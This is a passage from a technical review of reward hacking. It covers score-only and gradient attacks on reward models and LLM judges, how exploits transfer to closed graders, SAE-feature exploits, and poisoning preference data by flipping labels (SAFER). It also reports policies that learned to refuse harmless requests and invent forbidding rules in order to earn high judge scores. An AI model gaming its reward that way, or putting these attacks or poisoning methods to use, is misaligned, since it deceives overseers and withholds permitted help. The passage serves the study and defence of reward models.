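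These gains are modest, and the evidence that they come from less reward hacking is indirect, because the judge can also be fooled. However, one result suggests that resistance to attack itself helps. The policy trained on the most strongly hardened reward model did better than the policy trained on the ordinary one, even though the hardened model was slightly worse at predicting preferences on unaltered answers.

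### Attacking with scores alone

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, attacked a reward model using the scores that policies learn from, without using its gradients. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to produce whatever the reward model scored highly. They also scrambled the language model's tokens before the reward model scored them, which turned fluent sentences into nonsense, so the language model gained nothing by writing readable text.

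Their main target, the 8B Skywork model in the first table, ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. They tried two ways of scrambling the tokens and compared the results with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

| Text | Average score | Share outscoring GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | Not applicable |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Attack using mismatched vocabularies | 33.64 | 97.6% |
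| Attack using a shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% |

When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attack produced repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages. This scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Random tokens scored low, which shows that the reward model doesn't give high scores to all nonsense. The attacking model had to learn which nonsense scores well, and before training only about 1% of its shuffled answers outscored GPT-5's. The two attacks also outscored GPT-5's answers 97.9% and 92.9% of the time on a Skywork reward model built on a different language model, Qwen3.

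Withholding gradients therefore doesn't protect a reward model if attackers can get as many scores as they want. But the attack needed about 800,000 scores, because it made ten passes through 10,000 training prompts with eight answers to each. In Tamber and colleagues' experiment, a gradient attack on the same reward model used about 42,500 scores per answer. 800,000 scores would be enough for gradient attacks on only about 19 answers, or language-model attacks on about 26. The trained attacker is more efficient for someone who wants to cheat on many prompts, because it worked on new prompts without any further search.

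This comparison is rough because Tamber and colleagues edited existing bad answers, while Zhang, Huo and colleagues produced new text of up to 2,048 tokens. It still suggests that much of the advantage that public weights give attackers comes from unlimited scoring. An 8B reward model needs about 33 trillion operations to score a 2,048-token answer, so a processor running at 200 trillion operations a second could compute all 800,000 scores in about 36 hours. Generating the answers and training the attacker would take more time. If a company allowed each customer 1,000 scores a day, one customer would need more than two years to get that many.

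A company could make the attack even harder by returning only a decision, such as whether a text scored above a threshold. The attack also transferred token IDs from one vocabulary to another, and an outsider who can submit only ordinary text may not be able to reproduce every sequence.

### Whether a policy would learn to write gibberish

A policy in training usually incurs a drift penalty for producing gibberish, but an outsider does not. In Zhang, Huo and colleagues' attack, no such penalty applied to the text that the reward model read.

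In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) calculated how the penalty would affect text found with gradients. They searched for token sequences that score highly on Starling 7B, an older open reward model. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers from Llama 2. The natural logarithm of that sequence's probability under Llama 2 was about −1,340.

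Suppose a policy produces this text in a share $\alpha$ of its answers and otherwise behaves as before. If the text's original probability is $q$ and its score is $\Delta$ points above average, the gain in average score and the drift are approximately

$$\text{gain} = \alpha\,\Delta, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{q}.$$

Using the gibberish in 1% of answers raises the score by only about 0.02 points and causes a drift of 13.4. Keeping only the best one in 630,000 ordinary answers would cause the same drift and, according to Kwa and colleagues, raise the score by far more. The score gain from the gibberish would exceed the penalty only if the penalty's strength $\beta$ were below about 0.0014.

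The Skywork gibberish scores much higher, but it is also much longer. If each of its 2,048 tokens were as improbable as those in the Starling example, an advantage of 26 points would outweigh the KL penalty only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0013. The real threshold could be higher, because the gibberish repeats itself and repeated text is easy for language models to predict.

The penalty wouldn't help if a reward model gave some texts enormous scores. Suppose a text scores a million points above average and has an original probability of one in a billion. A policy that gave this text as one answer in 1,000 would raise its average score by 1,000 points and drift by only 0.014. Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward model's errors have sufficiently heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, a policy can reach any average score with almost no drift and without becoming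 more useful. They found little sign of such tails in the two open reward models they tested, although one test was ambiguous.

Some developers train without a drift penalty, but even then a policy would have trouble reaching the Skywork gibberish, because it starts out writing fluent text and most nonsense scores worse. When Zhang, Huo and colleagues cut their gibberish to 1,792 tokens, its average score was about 7, well below GPT-5's. It jumped above 30 only at the full length. If a policy moved towards this text gradually, its reward would fall for most of the way, so its updates would push it back.

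Policies are more likely to discover exploits that they can produce by chance. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) looked for such exploits in language models that judge whether an answer is correct. They note that gradient attacks find strings with a perplexity between a million and 100 million. This means that each token is, on average, at least as surprising as a one-in-a-million event, so a policy would never write these strings.

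They instead searched text that the judge was likely to write and found short strings with perplexity between 1 and 100. The strings worked well as a group against six general-purpose judges on four sets of problems. In 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and problem set, at least one string got the judge to accept a wrong answer on more than 90% of the problems. A typical single string worked about 30% of the time. These figures are for strings that replaced the whole answer. Adding the strings to an ordinary wrong answer was much less effective.

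The researchers then used one of these judges to train a small policy on mathematics problems, without showing the policy any of the strings. In five of ten runs, the policy learned to collect many undeserved rewards. Across these runs and similar ones on another set of problems, 88% of the wrong answers that the judge accepted were empty. No run failed in this way after the researchers trained the judge to reject the strings they had found. The policy had discovered an easy exploit from the judge's verdicts alone, so a published description of the exploit would have added little.

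### Moving an exploit from one grader to another

An outsider who practises on a public grader needs the exploit to transfer, meaning that it also works on the private one.

Some weaknesses are common to many reward models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on the same pairs of answers, each containing a good answer and one designed to exploit a reward model. Depending on the model, the good answer scored higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, so every model was vulnerable to some exploits. The models differed much more on specific exploits. When the bad answer removed expressions of uncertainty, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time and another 40%. A public report that reward models give hedged answers lower scores would therefore help an outsider exploit some private models much more than others.

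Attacks optimised for one reward model can be even more specific. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained policies to attack three large reward models. Attacks involving a Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks didn't transfer at all between two Nemotron models from NVIDIA. However, their method may understate transfer. To make sure that the answers were bad, it rewarded the attacker for finding text that a second reward model scored poorly. When they attacked the larger Nemotron model, the second model was the smaller one, so the method partly explains the lack of transfer in that direction.

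Li and colleagues found stronger transfer when they didn't penalise it. They tried strings that had fooled a 3B Llama judge on a 70B Llama reward model that scores answers from 1 to 5. Of the answers that people had rejected, 38% scored at least 4 without the strings and 81% did with them.

Transfer to specialised judges ranged from almost complete to almost none. Trying every string fooled one judge on nearly all the mathematics problems. The strings fooled another on fewer than 4% of the problems in any set, but an attack designed for that judge fooled it on 32% of the problems in one set.

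There is also evidence that attacks transfer from open models to closed ones, although it concerns language model judges rather than reward models. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that text optimised to manipulate the open model Llama-3-8B succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% of the time against GPT-4, both of which are now old models.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show that such transfer can happen unintentionally. They trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, and then trained policies on the small judges' scores. Some of the judges gave a score immediately, and policies trained on them came to receive nearly perfect scores from the small judge. But gpt-oss-120b rated those policies lower and lower, so these exploits didn't transfer. A drift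 penalty didn't prevent the exploits.

When the small judges had learned to copy the large model's written reasoning, however, policies trained on them also received high scores from gpt-oss-120b. They did this by refusing harmless requests, inventing rules that forbade those requests, and then praising the refusals. gpt-oss-120b continued to give high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this pattern.

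One of these policies, based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, also fooled GPT-4.1, a closed model that wasn't used in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to the comparison model's 90% of the time, compared with 85% for answers from Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the policy won only 39% of the time. Policies based on two other models didn't do as well.

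Liu and colleagues also trained judges that reasoned before scoring but hadn't copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The smaller of these agreed with gpt-oss-120b's scores almost as closely as its counterpart that had copied the reasoning (85.1 compared with 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet policies trained on it didn't learn to fool the large model. A public model can therefore agree with a private one on ordinary answers and still be of little use for practising attacks on it, because the two may make different mistakes.

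None of these experiments tested transfer to a closed reward model that gives only a score. The results for judges suggest that an outsider's chances are best when the public and private models share a base model or training data. The outsider doesn't need every exploit to transfer. If each had an independent 10% chance of working on the private model, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 20 worked. The real probability would be lower, because exploits developed on the same public model will often fail for the same reason. But the outsider needs only computing time to prepare them on the public model, and 20 submissions to test them on the private system.

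## Training a model directly on reward gradients or features

An attacker uses a reward gradient to raise the score of one text at a time. A developer can also use the gradient to adjust a policy's parameters, so that everything the policy produces afterwards tends to score higher. This use of gradients might encourage reward hacking the most, because training repeats the adjustment thousands of times.

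The effect of training on reward gradients is awkward to test in language models because they choose each token from a fixed list, and a gradient can't pass through that choice. Image generators don't have this problem because a pixel's colour can change by a tiny amount. Researchers can train the same image generator on the same reward model using either the reward model's gradient or only its scores, so image generators offer the closest available comparison.

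### Two ways to train an image generator

Many of these experiments used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. It starts with random noise $x_T$ and removes some of the noise in each of about 50 steps, guided by a text prompt $c$, until it reaches a finished image $x_0$. A reward model then scores the image. Gradient methods calculate how that score depends on the generator's parameters $\theta$:

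$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0,c) = \Big(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\, \nabla_{x_0}\, r(x_0,c).$$

The factor on the right is the image's reward gradient, and the factor on the left converts it into changes to the parameters.

Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL, 2023) stops generating an image at a random step near the end, predicts the finished image in a single step, scores the prediction and passes the gradient back through that prediction step. Clark, Vicol and colleagues introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). DRaFT finishes the image before scoring it, then passes the gradient back through the steps that produced it. Going back through all 50 steps worked poorly, apparently because the gradients became enormous. The original generator scored 0.270 on HPSv2, a reward model trained on human choices between images. Training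 through all 50 steps raised the score to 0.303, while training through only the last step raised it to 0.347.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DDPO, which needs only scores. It treats each step as a random choice, in which the generator proposes a slightly cleaner image and the sampler adds a little noise to the proposal. The update is

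$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x_0,c)\,\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the expected score and $p_\theta$ the probability of each choice. DDPO measures each score against the average for its prompt, so the choices behind better-than-average images become more likely and the others less likely. The reward gradient doesn't appear anywhere, so the reward can be anything that returns a number, such as the size of the image file.

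*ReDiF* (2025) explains that gradient training and score-only training estimate the same gradient on average if both use the same random sampling, but differ in how noisy the estimates are. It also argues that gradient training follows every direction that raises the score, including those that don't improve the image, while the randomness in score-only training smooths some of them out.

For example, suppose the score rises by 1 for each unit of some useful property $x$, but errors in the reward model add a ripple of $0.01\sin(1000x)$. The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 10, so the exact gradient at any one image mostly reflects the ripple. If training averages over random variation in $x$ with a standard deviation of 0.005, the ripple's slope falls below 0.0001, while the useful property's slope is still 1. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has almost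 800,000 colour values, so many tiny ripples could together produce visible noise and a much higher score. But gradient training also averages over prompts and starting noise, so the real difference may be smaller.

### How much faster gradients are

Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT raised scores from the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates images from 1 to 10, more than 200 times faster than DDPO. The fastest version of DRaFT was also about twice as fast as ReFL. The aesthetic predictor test used only 45 prompts, all animal names.

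Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller advantage in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, which compared the methods using 1.5 million prompts and 128 processors. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward, a reward model built from 137,000 expert comparisons, and had people judge the results. The table below gives ranks among five training methods but omits two of them.

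| Method | Uses the reward gradient? | Hours to converge | ImageReward score | Aesthetic score | Human preference rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.170 | 5.783 | Not applicable |
| ReFL | Yes | 6.9 | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 8.4 | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 12.1 | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |

Using gradients cut training time by 31% to 43%. The results differ partly because Clark and colleagues measured progress per scored image, while Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues measured hours. DRaFT also uses so much memory that each processor could handle only three images at once, compared with 16 for reinforcement learning.

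ReFL raised its score quickly but filled the images with excessive detail and high-frequency noise, a fine grain that varies from pixel to pixel. The researchers suggested that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradients.

### More hacking, or the same hacking sooner?

ReFL's noisy images don't settle this, because ReFL also reached a much higher score than the other methods. DRaFT and reinforcement learning are easier to compare, since they reached similar ImageReward scores. People preferred the images from reinforcement learning, and DRaFT's aesthetic score fell below the original model's. But the reinforcement learning runs included some ordinary training on captioned images to keep the generator close to its original behaviour, and the settings listed for DRaFT include none. Without this extra training, reinforcement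 learning produced grainy artifacts too.

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared images from DDPO, which uses only reward scores, with images from AlignProp, a gradient method similar to DRaFT. At nearly equal aesthetic scores of about 7, both sets had lost variety in their style, backgrounds and sunlight. The researchers also tested the generators on reward models they hadn't trained on. When DDPO updated its parameters 100 times per round instead of twice, it learned faster, but its results transferred less well to the other reward models. Aggressive training can therefore worsen hacking even without a reward gradient. Faster learning doesn't always have this effect, since the researchers' own score-only method, which also made 100 updates per round, learned faster than DDPO and transferred better.

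Other experiments with DDPO show that a generator can learn to exploit a reward using scores alone. Black and colleagues asked for a given number of animals and scored each image by how closely a description from LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, matched the prompt. The generator learned to write something like the number in the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. Researchers had described this weakness of image-reading models in 2021, but the generator found it through trial and error.

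When the reward was a large file size, DDPO eventually produced meaningless high-frequency noise. With a reward for images that compress badly, DRaFT similarly produced strong fine texture and an octopus with more than eight arms. These rewards favor such noise, so its presence doesn't show that a generator was trained on reward gradients.

There is good evidence that training on gradients makes a generator start hacking sooner, but only weak evidence that it causes more hacking at the same score. *ReDiF* notes that comparisons often change several things at once, because gradient training also tends to use a sampler without added noise and to stop the gradient after a few steps. A cleaner experiment would change only the source of the update.

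Reaching the hacking stage quickly can help an auditor. Clark and colleagues argue that finding the gaps between a reward and the intended behaviour is a crucial step in fixing the reward, and that faster training helps. Their small runs took about an hour and a half on four Google TPU chips, which was long enough to expose the aesthetic predictor's weakness. Anyone with a reward model's weights could run this kind of stress test before using the reward model to train a model for release.

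The researchers also tested whether gains on one reward model carried over to another. Training on PickScore, another model of human preferences, produced less than a quarter of the HPSv2 improvement that came from training on HPSv2 itself. This suggests that much of the improvement was specific to one reward model, though some of the gap may reflect real differences in what the two models measure. Shrinking the parameter changes after training reduced this overfitting better than stopping early or adding a drift penalty.

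### Image training in 2026

Recent score-only methods are still prone to reward hacking. *GARDO* (2025) trained generators to include the objects named in a prompt. Training with a newer algorithm, DiffusionNFT, lowered the generators' scores on other measures of image quality. A drift penalty largely prevented this but greatly slowed learning. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that hacking is usually worse when the reward checks something definite, such as whether an object is present. The generator may then leave out or simplify the background, sometimes very early in training.

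Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) conducted a more systematic study in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, which generates images token by token, much as a language model generates text. Their rewards were a human preference model (HPS), an object detector, a model that judges whether an image matches its prompt, and a combination of the first two.

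Each reward produced its own distortions. HPS led to oversaturated colours, and the run began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The object detector and the matching model led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Every reward also produced structural errors, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. Combining the preference model with the object detector helped only partly.

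The researchers then collected 202 pairs of images, each with one normal image and one with visible errors, and checked which image the reward models scored higher. HPS scored the normal image higher in 53% of pairs, close to chance, and the LAION aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the pairs. Training on these rewards therefore did little to discourage the errors.

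To repair this blind spot, Hong and colleagues used about 200 example images to refine the instructions for a general vision-language model, which then judged whether an image contained errors. It chose the normal image 80% of the time. Adding its judgement to the HPS reward raised the generator's realism score on WISE, a public benchmark, from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Training on HPS alone had already raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45, so a generator can evidently exploit a reward and still improve overall.

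This audit didn't require gradients or a feature dictionary. The researchers found the flaw by looking at the images and comparing their scores.

### Reward gradients in language model training

Wu and colleagues' method uses the reward gradient to assign credit for an answer's score to individual tokens. The common training method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) instead gives every token in an answer the same advantage $A$. It generates several answers to a prompt, and $A$ is positive for answers that scored above the group's average and negative for those that scored below.

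In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, published in October 2026, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) multiply the advantage by a different weight for each token. Their method, DATC, applies the gradient estimate of token swaps to every alternative token and combines the results with the probabilities that the policy gave to the alternatives. The result is $g_t$, the direction in which the policy's token preferences at position $t$ should move to raise the score. If $k_t$ is the direction that makes the chosen token more likely, the credit $d_t$ and weight $w_t$ are

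$$d_t = g_t^{\top}k_t, \qquad w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{A d_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and the weights average 1. If a three-token answer has $Ad_t/\tau$ values of 1, 0 and −1, the weights are about 2.0, 0.73 and 0.27. In the main experiments, DATC adjusted $\tau$ to keep every weight between 0.25 and 4.

The researchers trained four policies on open reward models from the Skywork family. GPT-4.1 judged their answers on two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Each cell below gives the GRPO result, then the DATC result.

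| Starting model | Reward model's score | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 10.9 → 13.4 | 37.4% → 49.6% | 28.5% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 13.8 → 14.4 | 72.8% → 73.7% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 4.6 → 11.8 | 9.7% → 12.6% | 2.8% → 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 19.6 → 24.7 | 21.6% → 27.1% | 8.4% → 9.4% |

DATC took only 5.7% to 9.1% more processor time than GRPO. Its advantage on the Qwen base model disappeared when the researchers shuffled the weights among the tokens in each answer, so the gradient must have supplied useful information about individual tokens. Wu and colleagues' method did about as well as GRPO in the same test.

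Hu and colleagues didn't test directly for reward hacking, but some of their results are relevant to it. Seven people compared answers to 120 prompts from four versions of the Qwen base model, each trained with a different method. DATC won on 65% of the prompts and GRPO on 17%, so on this model DATC's higher reward came with answers that people preferred. By the end of training, DATC's answers were also shorter than GRPO's on both base models, so padding is unlikely to explain its higher reward.

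The results for the instruction-tuned Qwen model are less reassuring. DATC improved its reward 29% more than GRPO did, but improved its AlpacaEval win rate only 9% more, and its answers were longer. The difference in win rate could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 is also an imperfect check, since the policy that learned to invent rules and refuse requests fooled it.

Each training run was also short, at about 16,000 answers, and penalized drift and excessive length, so it may have ended before serious hacking began. The comparison came after equal numbers of updates, when DATC had already reached higher rewards than GRPO, so it can't show whether DATC would hack more at the same reward.

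In one published example, an answer began by correcting "Greek Empire" to "Ancient Greece", and DATC gave the word "accurately" a very high weight. That weight may reflect the correction, or the reward model may simply give higher scores to answers that contain the word. In the second case, DATC would more quickly teach the policy to sound accurate.

DATC could speed this up only to a limited extent, because with a maximum weight of 4 it can give a token at most four times the advantage that GRPO would. Like Wu and colleagues' method, it also can't introduce a hack that the policy never tries.

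### Features as rewards

The image experiments include a reward that closely resembles a single feature. Black and colleagues describe the LAION aesthetic predictor as a linear model on top of CLIP, a network that relates images to text, so its score depends on how far CLIP's activations for an image lie along one direction. That direction was learned from 176,000 human ratings instead of by an SAE, but a generator can exploit it in the same way as an SAE feature.

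Generators did exploit it. The highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork, and training with DDPO turned realistic pictures of animals into artistic drawings. Training with DRaFT eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring image again and again. Clark and colleagues tried to prevent this by randomly disabling up to 95% of the units in the predictor during training, but the images still became nearly identical. A feature dictionary might label this direction "aesthetic quality", which would be roughly right for ordinary images but misleading once a generator had trained on it.

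The results described earlier for other kinds of model are mixed. Feature-based rewards didn't help the robots, but Prasad and colleagues' hallucination detector reportedly still worked after training. This is evidence against severe gaming, although one detector doesn't show how a policy would treat features for vaguer qualities such as helpfulness.

The risk of reward hacking may depend on which model the features come from. If they come from the policy's own activations, training can change those activations without improving the text. If they come from a separate model with fixed parameters, the policy can raise the reward only by changing its text, as with an ordinary reward model. Either way, the developer needs the weights of the model that computes the features, so outsiders couldn't train a policy directly on a published dictionary for a closed reward model.

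## Experiments that use feature dictionaries to manipulate reward models

Someone can also use a feature dictionary to manipulate a reward model without training a policy. They can look up which features raise the score and write answers that contain them, or use the features to choose which training data to corrupt. Researchers have tried both on open reward models.

### Writing answers to match the features

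In 2024, Riggs and Brinkmann looked for exploitable features in a reward model built on GPT-J, a language model from 2021. They trained SAEs on six of its layers and ran their deletion tests on the 2,000 preference pairs with the widest score gaps, out of about 155,000.

They then wrote short answers by hand to check what the features responded to. A correct answer about the capital of France scored higher with "Thank you. No problem!" added, although the user hadn't thanked anyone. An answer that conceded an error and told the user they were right also scored much higher, as did similar answers to questions about Huckleberry Finn, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Other features lowered the score for bad reasons. "I don't know" scored −7.19, less than an irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France. Made-up web addresses also scored below an irrelevant fact about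 Paris.

Riggs and Brinkmann found it surprisingly easy to change the score in the direction they expected, but harder to undo an exploit. When they deleted three features related to conceding errors, the score of the conceding answer fell, but not to the level of an ordinary answer. Deleting five features that responded to parts of web addresses didn't close that gap either. This gives an exploiter an advantage, because a sentence added to an answer activates every feature that responds to it, including ones nobody has identified, while a developer who repairs the model by deleting features has to find them all.

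The reward model was weak even for its time, so these exploits are weak evidence about current reward models. The test prompts were under 100 tokens long and covered a single exchange. Some influential features, such as those for film titles and famous people, didn't lead to working exploits. The assistant in the training data may also never have thanked the user in this way, in which case the model was scoring unfamiliar text poorly.

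A commenter asked whether the dictionary was necessary, and whether its features would beat what developers already do with scores alone, which is to read high-scoring answers, guess what they have in common, and test the guess by editing an answer. Riggs replied that features help to isolate an effect. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test for length may accidentally remove its final punctuation, and the features would reveal the second change. But Riggs and Brinkmann didn't compare the two methods. Another commenter traced some of the reward model's preferences to its public training data by counting phrases there, without using the model itself.

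### Choosing which labels to flip

The SAFER experiments by Shi and colleagues come closer to a controlled test because they compare a dictionary with other ways of choosing which training data to poison. The researchers trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs from two public safety datasets, then trained an SAE on each model's activations.

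To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activation over all the chosen answers, $h_i^{+}$, and over all the rejected ones, $h_i^{-}$, and calculated

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}}{h_i^{+} + h_i^{-} + C}.$$

The constant $C$ is the average total activation of a feature, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme values of $s_i$. If a feature's activations add up to 900 on chosen answers and 300 on rejected ones, and $C$ is 300, then $s_i$ is 0.4. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative values for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received the top rating.

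They then gave each preference pair a score of its own:

$$S = \frac{\Phi(y_c)}{T_c} - \frac{\Phi(y_r)}{T_r}, \qquad \Phi(y) = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{safe}} h_i(y) \;-\! \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{unsafe}} h_j(y).$$

Here $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected answers, and $T_c$ and $T_r$ are their lengths in tokens. Safe features have positive $s_i$, and unsafe features have negative $s_i$. A pair gets a high $S$ if, for example, the chosen answer refuses to help with a crime and the rejected one gives instructions. The researchers poisoned the data by swapping the labels of the pairs with the highest $S$, then trained a new reward model on it.

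They tested the new models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The table shows the results for the 1B model.

| How the researchers chose pairs to flip | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs flipped | 92.30 | 92.30 | 89.39 |
| At random | 93.24 | 92.84 | 84.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini's ranking | 92.30 | 91.89 | 76.82 |
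| Gap between the two answers' scores | 89.86 | 77.70 | 57.54 |
| Dictionary trained on general text only | 91.08 | 73.78 | 87.99 |
| Dictionary also tuned on the safety data | 83.11 | 71.76 | 91.34 |

Flipping about 510 labels chosen with the tuned dictionary lowered the reward model's safety score by nine points. Flipping as many labels on pairs chosen by score gap lowered it by less than three. By interpolation, an attacker using score gaps would have to flip about four times as many labels to do the same harm to the 1B model, and nearly six times as many for the 3B model. The dictionary's advantage shrinks with more poisoning. At 5% poisoning, the score-gap method did about as much harm to the 1B model as the dictionary did at 2.5%.

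The dictionary also made the attack more selective. Flipping 5% of labels, chosen by score gap, ruined the 1B model's chat ability, which a developer would probably notice. With either dictionary, chat ability hardly changed. A safety test would still show a lower score, but the developer might not know how high the score should have been.

The advantage at 0.5% depended on tuning the SAE on the same safety data. Using the general dictionary did less harm than using the score gap at every poisoning rate below 5%, although it preserved chat ability better. Even the general dictionary was built from the safety reward model's own activations, so a ready-made dictionary for another model might do worse.

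The result at 0.5% may also overstate the method's effect. Shi and colleagues tested eleven variations, each changing one setting, such as the layer or the number of features. At 0.5%, all eleven did less harm than the main version, and their average safety score was 86.9. One of them, which used 16 features instead of 32, did less harm than the score-gap method. At 5%, though, eight of the eleven did more harm than the main version, so the method's success there doesn't depend on the main version's particular settings.

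An attacker who relied on the written labels alone could have made mistakes. GPT-4o described the feature with the largest $s_i$, 0.59, as capturing content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes. But its $s_i$ is positive, so the feature was more active in the chosen answers, possibly because refusals often name the harm they decline to help with. Similarly, the researchers' list of unsafe features includes one that, according to a human reader, responds to text about avoiding violence.

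### What the poisoner still needs

Most outsiders can't alter preference labels. Even an annotator who labels a random 5% of the dataset would be assigned only about 25 of the 510 highest-ranked pairs. To flip 510 labels, the annotator would have to use the top tenth of their own pairs, most of which rank below the top 510, and this would probably do less harm. The attack suits someone who controls a whole dataset, such as a supplier or someone who uploads an altered copy of a public one.

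Such an attacker would gain little from a published dictionary. Shi and colleagues trained the SAE and extracted the features in about 15 hours on a single gaming graphics card. The datasets and the original language models are public, so an attacker could repeat this work cheaply by following the published method, which saves more effort than the dictionary does.

The researchers also didn't train a policy on the poisoned scores, so it isn't clear how much less safe the policy would become. In a smaller test of whether a feature affected the score directly, they multiplied one safety feature's activation by five. This raised the scores of chosen answers by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs, but by only 0.02 points in 20 chat pairs.

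### Cleaning data with the same features

The same ranking can be used to clean preference data. Pairs with a very low $S$ seem to reward unsafe answers, so Shi and colleagues discarded the lowest-ranked 2% to 10% of the dataset. Discarding 4% gave the best result, raising the safety score from 92.30 to 94.20 for the 1B model and from 94.86 to 96.46 for the 3B model.

Cleaning the data raised scores much less than poisoning lowered them, partly because a model that starts at 92.30 can gain at most 7.7 points. Cleaning removed about a quarter of the 1B model's errors and almost a third of the 3B model's, while flipping 0.5% of the labels more than doubled the 1B model's errors. Poisoning still had the larger effect, and it altered far fewer pairs, but a defender starting from a noisier dataset would have more to gain.

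Some of the improvement could be noise. Discarding pairs at random gave the 1B model safety scores between 91.22 and 92.97. Cleaning with the general dictionary lowered the score to 90.27 when the researchers discarded 4% and raised it to 93.51 when they discarded 8%.

Some useful pairs also have a low $S$. In one example, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen answer gives writing advice, and the rejected one refuses, mistaking the request for a question about poison. The pair has a negative score, although it trains the reward model not to reward needless refusals. Discarding many pairs like this could make a policy refuse more harmless requests.

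Cleaning should work much better against the poisoning attack itself. When an attacker flips a pair's label, the two answers swap and $S$ becomes $-S$, so a pair from the top of the ranking moves to the bottom. A defender with a similar dictionary who discarded the lowest-ranked few percent would remove many of the flipped pairs. Shi and colleagues cleaned only unpoisoned data, so this remains untested. An attacker who expected this cleaning could flip less extreme pairs, but would then do less harm per label.

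### Reward models with editable features

Zhang and colleagues built SARM, a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of SAE features. It keeps the first half of a language model and passes the activations at the last token of an answer through an SAE's encoder. The version built from an 8B model uses at most 192 features for any one answer, so an auditor can list every contribution to a score.

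This transparency doesn't seem to make the scores less accurate. The 8B-based version scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for an older Skywork reward model and 72.3% for GPT-4.1 used as a judge. Other researchers have built similar tools. *SparseRM* (2025) trains a small reward model on SAE features using limited preference data, and *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function and breaks it down into features that auditors can link to known hacks.

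Setting a spurious feature's weight to zero in SARM leaves the score unchanged for any answer in which the feature is inactive. But a flaw may be spread over several features, as Riggs and Brinkmann found. At least three SARM features respond to polite closings. "Ethical considerations" responded to an offer of further help, "General advice" to a passage ending "Happy reading!", and "Guidance and support" to "Take care!" and another offer of help. All three have positive weights, so setting them to zero might reduce the reward for pleasantries, but it would also reduce the reward for some useful advice.

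Exploiters can read the same weights and sort them in seconds. Predicting how a change to the text will affect the score is harder, because only the strongest 192 features are included in the sum. Adding a sentence that activates one rewarded feature may push another out of the top 192. An exploiter would still have to test the new answer, but could use the sorted weights to choose what to test.

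Editable weights also make tampering easier. Someone could download a SARM model, reverse the weights on a few safety features and upload the altered copy under a similar name. This would need no training data and almost no computation. But anyone who has an ordinary reward model's weights can already fine-tune it to fail, and a SARM user could detect the change by comparing the copy's feature weights with the original's.

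Researchers can also edit existing reward models. *SteerRM* (2026) generates pairs of answers that differ in format or style, finds the SAE features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them when the model scores an answer. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses features to detect and correct unstable preferences. These methods require access to the model's activations but no retraining.

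### Whether simpler methods would work as well

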